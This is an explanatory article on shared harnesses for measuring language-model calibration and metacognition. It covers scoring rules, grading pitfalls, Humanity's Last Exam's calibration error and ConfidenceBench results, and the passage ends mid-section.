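# Shared evaluation harnesses for measuring language model calibration and metacognition

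## Confidence, correctness and the scores that compare them

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. If the model also gives a confidence, a number estimating how likely its answer is to be right, a user can check the doubtful answers and accept the rest, as long as the confidence is reliable. A calibration harness is software that tests this reliability. It gives many models the same questions, collects each model's confidence by one fixed procedure, and scores the confidence against whether the answers were right.

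Many researchers have tested the calibration and metacognition of language models, each with their own prompts, question sets and formulas. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that these differences make the findings hard to compare. A shared harness could fix this, but only if its builders know which settings change the results.

### One item, from question to score

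An item consists of a question and a reference answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra". The harness puts the question in a prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that requests only the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Suppose the model replies "Sydney" and 0.8. The harness splits the reply into an answer and a confidence, compares the answer with the reference, and stores a correctness label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one like this. A score then compares the confidence with the label. Squared error, for instance, gives (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The model's result is the average score over all items.

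Each step involves a choice that is easy to miss. Tian and colleagues also tried asking for the guess first and the probability in a second turn. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error (formula below) was 0.068 with one turn and 0.131 with two.

Errors in marking answers can distort measures of how informative a model's confidence is. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) collected 224,000 answers from four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The first two versions of the paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model the least informative. Cacioli withdrew this finding in the third version because it was largely an effect of sentence length. The automatic grader had compared strings and failed whenever a right answer was inside a longer sentence, which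 lowered the wordiest model's score most. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that the grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With a better grader, Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 13.3 points of accuracy and fell from first to third of the four on the informativeness of its confidence. The better grader still makes errors. Human judges found that 18.4% of a further sample of answers it had rejected were right.

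Tian and colleagues used a second language model to decide whether an answer meant the same thing as the reference. They used GPT-3.5 for two of their datasets but GPT-4 for TriviaQA, because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator on that dataset.

### Calibration, discrimination and metacognition

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right; if it is perfect, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high its confidence is overall. A model can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect because anyone who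 knew this pattern could identify every error, but calibration is very poor because the answers given 99% confidence are never right. Poor calibration misleads users who take the stated confidence at face value. Without any discrimination, the stated confidence may be accurate for the model's answers in general, but it doesn't help users judge whether a particular answer is right.

Metacognition is a wider term, from psychology, for monitoring one's own knowledge or reasoning and acting on the result. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished monitoring, which is forming a judgement about one's own thinking, from control, which is using that judgement to change what one does next. A student who senses that a chapter has not sunk in is monitoring, and exercises control by rereading it. When a language model writes a confidence of 0.3 beside an answer, that is at most monitoring.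 Control would be declining to answer, or looking the matter up, because of the 0.3. Calibration and discrimination scores therefore test only monitoring and leave control untested. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which information that predicted a model's success was present but the model did not adapt its behaviour to it.

### Three sources of confidence

Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes. It takes a single call to obtain, and it is what ordinary users see. Its known weakness is that it varies little. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that before any special training, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct mostly gave values in a narrow range, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

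Token confidence comes from inside the model. Before it writes a token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Cacioli takes the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and averages their logarithms:

token confidence = (1/L) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The score is finely graded, but Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency, and a low value may mean only that the model split its probability between two wordings of the same fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by showing the model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability it gave to "True", which they call P(True).

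Agreement among repeated samples can measure confidence without access to the model's internals. The harness asks the same question n times with random sampling and uses the share of replies that match the most common answer as the confidence score. Tian and colleagues used n = 10, again with a language model deciding which replies were equivalent. The method takes n times as much compute, and ten samples can only give scores in steps of 0.1. A model that repeats the same misconception in all ten samples is also scored as fully confident.

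Which of these measures a closed API permits can change over time. (A closed API is a commercial interface through which customers send and receive text without access to the model's parameters.) Stated confidence is always available. Agreement is also available, but it can require more calls. According to a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, each request can return only one reply, so ten samples take ten calls. According to the same page, the API ignores requests for token probabilities, which programmers call logprobs.

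The evidence on logprobs for other companies' newest models is mostly users' reports, which consistently suggest that access is limited. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) do not support logprobs, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. In a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user found that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the request enforced a fixed JSON format. This is a problem for harnesses because a fixed format is the easiest way to make replies machine-readable. OpenAI's guide to its current models offers no setting that turns reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, so this way of getting logprobs probably won't work for that model. A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in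 the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that both Google models return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. A harness that has to cover closed models can therefore use stated confidence and, with a larger budget, agreement, but can use token confidence only for open-weight models and a few others.

### The scores

Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, yᵢ for its correctness label and N for the number of items. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

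Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The log score replaces the square with a logarithm:

Log = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. They differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log sum. At a confidence of 1.0, it adds 1 to the Brier sum and infinity to the log sum. Models do report 100% confidence, so a harness that uses the log score has to cap confidences below 1, and the choice of cap affects the result.

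Both are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability that the answer is right and p the reported one. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the reported confidence and q is the forecaster's actual confidence. The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so reporting any other number worsens the expected score. Absolute error does not have this property. Its expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so a forecaster who is 70% sure does best by claiming 100%. A harness that scored confidence by absolute error, and told the models so, would encourage them to exaggerate.

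Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting the answers into bins by confidence. Within each bin Bₘ it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and it averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

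AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the confidences perfectly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. ECE doesn't measure discrimination, and it is not a proper scoring rule, because a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect ECE regardless of how well it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it can be split into parts that measure each separately.

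Papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas. Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each and take absolute gaps, while Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared gaps. Tian and colleagues also use "AUC" for the area under a curve that plots accuracy against coverage, the share of questions the model answers when it skips those it is least sure of. This is a different quantity from AUROC, but Steyvers and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, among others, for the pairwise probability that AUROC measures. ECE also has the problem that bins with few answers show gaps by chance alone.

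### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models answer ten questions and each gets six right. Model A's stated confidence is 60% on every answer. Model B's is 90% on its right answers and 50% on its wrong ones.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.26 | A |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B |
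| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.106 | B |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.340 | B |

A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the gap is 0. B's answers fall in two bins. The six at 90% confidence were all right, a gap of 0.1, and the four at 50% were all wrong, a gap of 0.5. Weighted by the share of answers in each bin, B's average gap is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.106 for B and (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24 for A. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. B's confidence is higher for the right answer in all 24 pairs, while A's is the same for both answers in every pair.

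The choice of score therefore determines both the ranking and the size of the gap. With squared gaps, as Tian and colleagues describe them, B's ECE would be 0.106 instead of 0.26.

Model B is better for most purposes because its confidences are easy to correct. A set of practice questions shows that its "90%" answers are always right and its "50%" answers always wrong, so they can be relabelled 100% and 0%. Relabelling can't help A in this way, because A gives every answer the same confidence. Tian and colleagues apply a mild form of this correction, temperature scaling, which raises the confidences to a fitted power and renormalises them. Fitted on a fifth of the questions in SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and tested on the rest, it cut the ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.084. Still, A is safer for some uses. Its confidences give exactly the number of wrong answers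 to expect among the ten, whereas B's add up to 7.4 right answers when there were six. A user who sees B's uncorrected "50%" will also trust some answers that are wrong.

In Cacioli's corrected data, keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest token confidence raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, initially the most accurate of the four models, had the smallest gain, from 62.7% to 80.1%. The better a model's discrimination, the more it gained, whereas the order of the gains did not follow accuracy. With only four models, this is suggestive at best.

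### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC is also flawed, because a higher score may reflect a better grasp of the task rather than better monitoring. A model that finds a task easy has clear evidence for most of its answers, which makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones afterwards. Psychologists found this problem with human subjects and addressed it with signal detection theory, a model of how an observer distinguishes two kinds of stimulus.

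Take sentences that are either negative or positive in tone. The theory supposes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, that the amounts for the two kinds follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the observer answers "positive" above some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the task sensitivity:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

The hit rate (HR) is the share of positive sentences that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of negative sentences that the observer calls positive. The function z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

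Meta-d′ runs the theory backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually seen. One finds it by maximum likelihood:

(meta-d′, criteria) = argmax L(d, criteria | confidence ratings)

The criteria are the cut-offs between answers and between confidence levels, and the fit holds the answer cut-off, relative to sensitivity, at its observed value. Both quantities are in the same unit, so one can divide:

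M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. If an observer with a d′ of 2 gave the ratings that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 would give, the M-ratio would be 0.75. The M-ratio can exceed 1 when more information arrives between the answer and the rating.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, rising and falling with d′. Someone using AUROC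 alone would have concluded that these two models monitor themselves better on some tasks than on others. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task even had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task, though this comparison changes both model and task, and the researchers picked it to make their point. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed.

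The same apparatus can measure one form of control. In a second experiment the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and the researchers looked at whether the cut-off moved:

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

GPT-5 moved away from the risky answer in every task, and the other two models did so in most conditions. In most comparisons, d′ did not change clearly. Switching answers at random would have lowered it, so this result is consistent with the models giving up their weakest judgements first. The researchers do not claim that the models monitor themselves rather than imitate people who do.

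The M-ratio requires a choice between two answers, but most benchmark questions have more than two options or are open-ended. Servajean and Servajean say open answers can be relabelled "correct" and "incorrect", but warn that the assumptions may fail. Cacioli did this in an earlier version but now rejects it, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness by confidence, which forces their ratio to be near 1. Cacioli instead uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, I(correct; confidence) / H(correct), where I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the ten-question example, this share is 0 for A and 1 for B. It ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC did, so a harness for open questions may lose little by reporting AUROC alongside accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite Cacioli for cases in which AUROC and the M-ratio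 rank models in opposite orders, but their account appears to rest on the superseded version, so it is not a sound basis for further work.

### The early studies and what came after

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, did much to start this line of work. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. When a question listed its options by letter, the probabilities that the largest models gave to each letter closely matched how often that option was correct. The match improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. They also trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. These predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training but poorly calibrated on new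 kinds. Models further trained on human preferences, as most chatbots are, looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

Tian and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their "conditional probabilities", often with half the ECE. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for conditional probabilities. But few of the APIs exposed token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the conditional probabilities from ten samples per question. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, and the result provides little evidence about token confidence. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where ChatGPT's ECE was 0.389.

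Steyvers and colleagues, summarizing later and less favorable research, write that stated confidence often performs worse than confidence inferred from token probabilities or repeated samples. In their own tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and an ECE of 0.75. After they trained the model further, with target confidences derived from agreement among its own samples, AUROC rose to 0.76 and ECE fell to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed across their three training domains, so better answers cannot explain the gain. However, training a model to give a numerical confidence in a single answer did not reliably improve its ability to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that choice did not reliably improve its numerical confidence. Training on both tasks together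 gave broader gains. If both kinds of report drew on one underlying sense of certainty, one would expect the improvement to carry over more readily.

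## Humanity's Last Exam: a calibration figure reported beside accuracy

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. About 41% are mathematics. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the others need a short exact answer. The organisers publish each model's calibration error next to its accuracy and obtain both with one prompt, one judge and one formula. HLE therefore already has much of what a shared harness needs, but its calibration error is easy to misread.

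The way questions were chosen for the exam makes the models used to screen them look overconfident. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers tried each submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 200 of them wrong. If the exam keeps only those 200, the model has 80% confidence and almost no right answers. The effect is probably weaker for later models, which were not used in the screening, but they may fail on many of the same questions.

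### From the prompt to the stored confidence

The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order and in one reply. The organisers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0 where the API allows it. Another model, o3-mini, then compares the reply with the reference answer. It records the final answer, its reasoning about whether that answer matches the reference, a yes or no for correctness, and the confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's public leaderboard page, warns that a different judge or judging prompt could change some results slightly, for example by accepting more or less rounding.

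The judge is instructed to record a confidence of 100% when a reply doesn't state one. This matters most when a model declines to answer, because a reply of "I don't know" contains neither a final answer nor a confidence. A judge that follows the instructions therefore marks it as wrong with 100% confidence.

A few missing confidences can change the result a lot. Suppose a model is right on 10% of the questions and states 10% confidence in all but 200 of its 2,500 replies, which give no confidence. Its calibration error should be 0. Setting the missing values to 100 raises the error to about 25 points if the model is also right on 10% of those 200 replies. A harness should store missing confidences separately and publish how many there were. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the exam, documented on a page also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, has the same default of 100.

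### The root-mean-square calibration error

HLE takes its calibration code from Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, a paper about image classifiers, and Scale AI runs it with the default settings. The formula is in *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper on image classifiers:

RMS error = √[ Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² ]

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula, but the gaps are squared before averaging, so large gaps count for more. *AugMix* also sorts the answers by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, instead of dividing the confidence scale into fixed ranges. HLE's 2,500 answers therefore fill 25 bins, each small enough to show a gap of a few points by chance.

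In the ten-question example, Model B's gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 give an ECE of 0.26 but an RMS error of 0.33. The HLE figure is an RMS error, so it can't be compared with an ECE from another paper, although papers call both "calibration error".

*AugMix* notes that the Brier score is the square of the RMS error plus a second term, refinement, which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels. Model A's Brier score of 0.24 was all refinement, and Model B's 0.106 was all calibration error. HLE publishes only the calibration part. The refinement part, which is lower when a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, could be computed from the same stored replies.

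Small coding details can also change the measured error. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a third-party port of Hendrycks's function. The port sorts the answers, cuts them into bins of 100 and adds any remainder to the last bin. But the loop that sums the gaps stops one bin early, so it leaves out the most confident answers. If the gap is the same in all 25 bins, this lowers the error only slightly, from 85 points to about 83. In the example with 200 missing confidences, the error falls further, from 25 points to 18, because the omitted bin holds half of them.

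### The published results

When the exam was first published, Scale AI reported accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Phan and colleagues later listed eight models with errors from 73% to 89%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published the peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in *Nature* in 2026. It adds three models released after the exam became public and says that "most models" have errors above 70%, where the earlier paper said all did.

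| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 |

Scale AI's leaderboard of 7 August 2025 has 33 entries, and 28 of them have calibration errors of 70% or more. The other five all have accuracies above 14%. None of these figures covers a model released in 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well current models are calibrated.

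### Why the error moves with accuracy

A model that gave 80% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of about 70 points at 10% accuracy, about 20 points at 60%, and zero at 80%. If its accuracy rose to 95%, the error would go back up to 15 points. Its AUROC would be 0.5 throughout, and only its knowledge of the subject matter would have improved.

The same dependence affects models whose confidence varies. The weighted average of the gaps across all bins is simply the average confidence minus the accuracy, and a root mean square can't be smaller than the size of the average. So

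RMS error ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

A model with 8% accuracy and an average confidence of 93% must have a calibration error of at least 85 points, however well it ranks its answers. The early HLE errors mostly reflect this gap between confidence and accuracy. They are good evidence that models stated high confidence on an exam they were failing, but almost no evidence about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With 8% accuracy on 2,500 questions, o1 had about 200 right answers and 2,300 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate discrimination with an AUROC.

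Comparing models with similar accuracy removes most of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 21.6% accuracy, had a calibration error of 72 points, while OpenAI's o3, at 20.3%, had an error of 34. The small gap in accuracy can't explain that difference. Either o3's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, or o3 just stated lower confidence overall.

### The study of o3 and o4-mini

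In April 2025, Scale AI's researchers investigated calibration in o3 and o4-mini after noticing that the two new models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's error with a random baseline that keeps the model's answers but replaces every confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

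| Model on HLE | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (high, text-only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

Three of the four models would have scored better with random confidences, and o3 did not do significantly better than random. The random baseline falls from 45 for o1 to 36 for o3, although random confidences reflect no self-knowledge. o3's stated confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, whereas o1's were mostly high. Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers into ten confidence ranges, plotted the accuracy of each, and saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. o3's low error therefore came mostly from stating lower confidences.

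Three of the published calibration errors are lower than the inequality above allows, by more than rounding can explain. For example, o1's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 85 points, but its reported error is 83. Leaving out the most confident bin, as pytorch-ood's port does, would cause a shortfall of about this size, but so might a difference in how the two columns treat missing confidences. The discrepancy is too small to change the findings, but a harness could run this check automatically on every result.

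To see whether o3 was underconfident in general, Han and colleagues then ran the same pipeline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that all four models can solve almost perfectly.

| Model on GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |
| o4-mini (high) | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |

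o3 had the lowest calibration error on HLE and by far the highest on GSM8K. o1 did almost the opposite, with an error of 4 on GSM8K, because stating 100% confidence every time works well on a test where nearly every answer is right. Which model ranks best by calibration error therefore depends on how difficult the questions are.

The models adjusted their confidence to difficulty to some extent. o3's average confidence was 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K, and o4-mini's was 22 points lower. o1's was only 7 points lower, although its accuracy was 88 points lower. Han and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models are not completely uncalibrated. o3's results suggest some sensitivity to how hard a whole test is, but they show little ability to pick out its own errors within HLE. An AUROC for each test would have shown this more clearly than the plots.

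Han and colleagues also changed the GSM8K prompt slightly, asking the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer. o3 never gave the explanation, but it stopped giving confidences below 50%. Its average confidence rose from 84% to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, while accuracy hardly changed. Much of o3's apparent underconfidence thus depended on one phrase in the prompt. Its HLE figure could be just as sensitive, but they did not report the new prompt's effect there. They also considered measuring confidence by repeated sampling, but estimated that this would take about 100 times the compute.

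### Wrong reference answers look like overconfidence

If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence gets the same score as one that confidently invents something. Let a be the share of questions a model truly answers correctly and e the share of reference answers that are wrong. If wrong references are equally common among the questions the model gets right, and its own wrong answers never match them, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e). A model that correctly states a confidence of a on every answer then appears overconfident by

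a − a(1 − e) = a · e

The HLE consortium estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public reference answers. If all of these answers are wrong, a model with 20% true accuracy would appear about 3 points more overconfident than it is, and this error would grow to about 14 points for a model with 90% true accuracy. A perfect model that was always 100% confident would have a calibration error of about 15 points.

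The equal-share assumption is probably too generous to HLE. When a model correctly answered a question with a wrong reference, the filter counted the answer as wrong and kept the question, so it may have collected bad references. But label errors can't explain the early results. Even if o1 had been right on every disputed question, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by about 70 points. On GSM8K, by contrast, the calibration errors of 3 or 4 points for the three most confident models could come entirely from bad labels and judging mistakes.

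The 15.4% is uncertain. It comes from the second of two audits, in which students from leading US universities solved a sample of questions and discussed disagreements with the question writers. Phan and colleagues report a sample of 300 questions, but the number is 200 in the *Nature* version. With 200, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the consortium found disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. It also cites an estimate from FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The consortium argues that one reviewer is not enough, since some answers depended on a decades-old paper or a basic concept that only one of several experts recognised. This is a fair point about disputed answers, although the consortium is defending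 its own exam. Question reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if it would take them more than five minutes, so a substantial number of errors is not surprising.

### From 2,700 questions to 2,500

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* preserves the leaderboard for an earlier version with 2,700 questions. On 3 April 2025 the organisers replaced it with the final set of 2,500. They removed questions with errors that the public had reported, and questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. To find the searchable questions, they looked for ones that models got right with search tools but wrong without them, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve of good ones, so the two versions differ by more than 200 questions.

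Scale AI says that the models of the time performed similarly on both versions, which is plausible because their accuracies were low. If the organisers had removed 200 questions that a model got wrong and changed nothing else, an accuracy of 10% would have risen to 10.8%. For a model that always gives the same high confidence, the calibration error would have fallen by the same 0.8 points. At 60% accuracy, the same removal would have raised accuracy to 64.8%. The calibration error of a model that always gives 80% confidence would then have fallen from 20 points to about 15, with no change in its answers or confidence. Comparing results across versions therefore requires running the same models on both.

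Future revisions may matter more, because the organisers plan a version called HLE-Rolling that they will update regularly with corrections and new questions. Its scores will be hard to interpret without the date of the question set. Even now, the number of questions doesn't reliably identify the version, since the UK institute's documentation, whose changelog runs to April 2026, still describes an exam of 3,000 questions.

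## ConfidenceBench: stated probabilities scored by squared error

HLE's calibration error doesn't measure discrimination. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The July 2026 version of the test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask where an object ends up, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. Mathematics questions are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. "Unknowable" questions ask about facts that a model can't have seen, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

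The researchers prompted each model to reply with a JSON object containing the letter of its answer and a whole-number probability from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each at temperature 1.0, for 600 replies per model. One volunteer also answered all 200 questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

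An older web page, *Confidence Bench*, describes a version with 100 questions, a confidence scale from 1 to 10 and scores from −10,000 to 1,000. The human tester scored 397, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. Despite the shared name, these scores are on a different scale from the 2026 results.

### The results

A test-taker who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this as their baseline.

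| Tester | Brier score | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3 | 0.344 |

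Five models did worse than the baseline: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and the last three in the table. Flash-Lite was by far the worst. Nearly all of its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

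The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, because Opus 4.6 has a slightly lower Brier score before rounding. That difference is far too small to support the conclusion, and the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. Their smoothed ECE is better evidence for the conclusion, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini.

### Murphy's decomposition

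The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is made up of three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (confₘ − accₘ)²
resolution = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − a)²
uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Group m contains the nₘ answers with stated confidence confₘ, accₘ is the fraction of them that are correct, and a is the accuracy over all N answers. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error from HLE, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy a and is largest when a is 50%.

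Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple explanation of why this works. Replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of its group lowers the Brier score by the reliability term, because the confidences are now perfectly calibrated. Then replacing them all with the overall accuracy a raises the score by the resolution term, because the confidences no longer distinguish between answers. The result is a(1 − a), the uncertainty term. In the earlier ten-question example, uncertainty is 0.24 for both models. Model A's resolution is zero, while Model B's is 0.24, which cancels the uncertainty completely.

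A weather forecaster can't change the uncertainty term, which depends on how often it rains. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tests models on prediction-market events, which are also outside the forecaster's control. On events resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. On ConfidenceBench, however, the event is whether the model's own answer is correct, so a model that answers more questions correctly usually has a lower uncertainty term. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore warns that the term is comparable only within one model and dataset.

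If a tester always stated their own overall accuracy, reliability and resolution would both be zero, and the Brier score would equal the uncertainty term:

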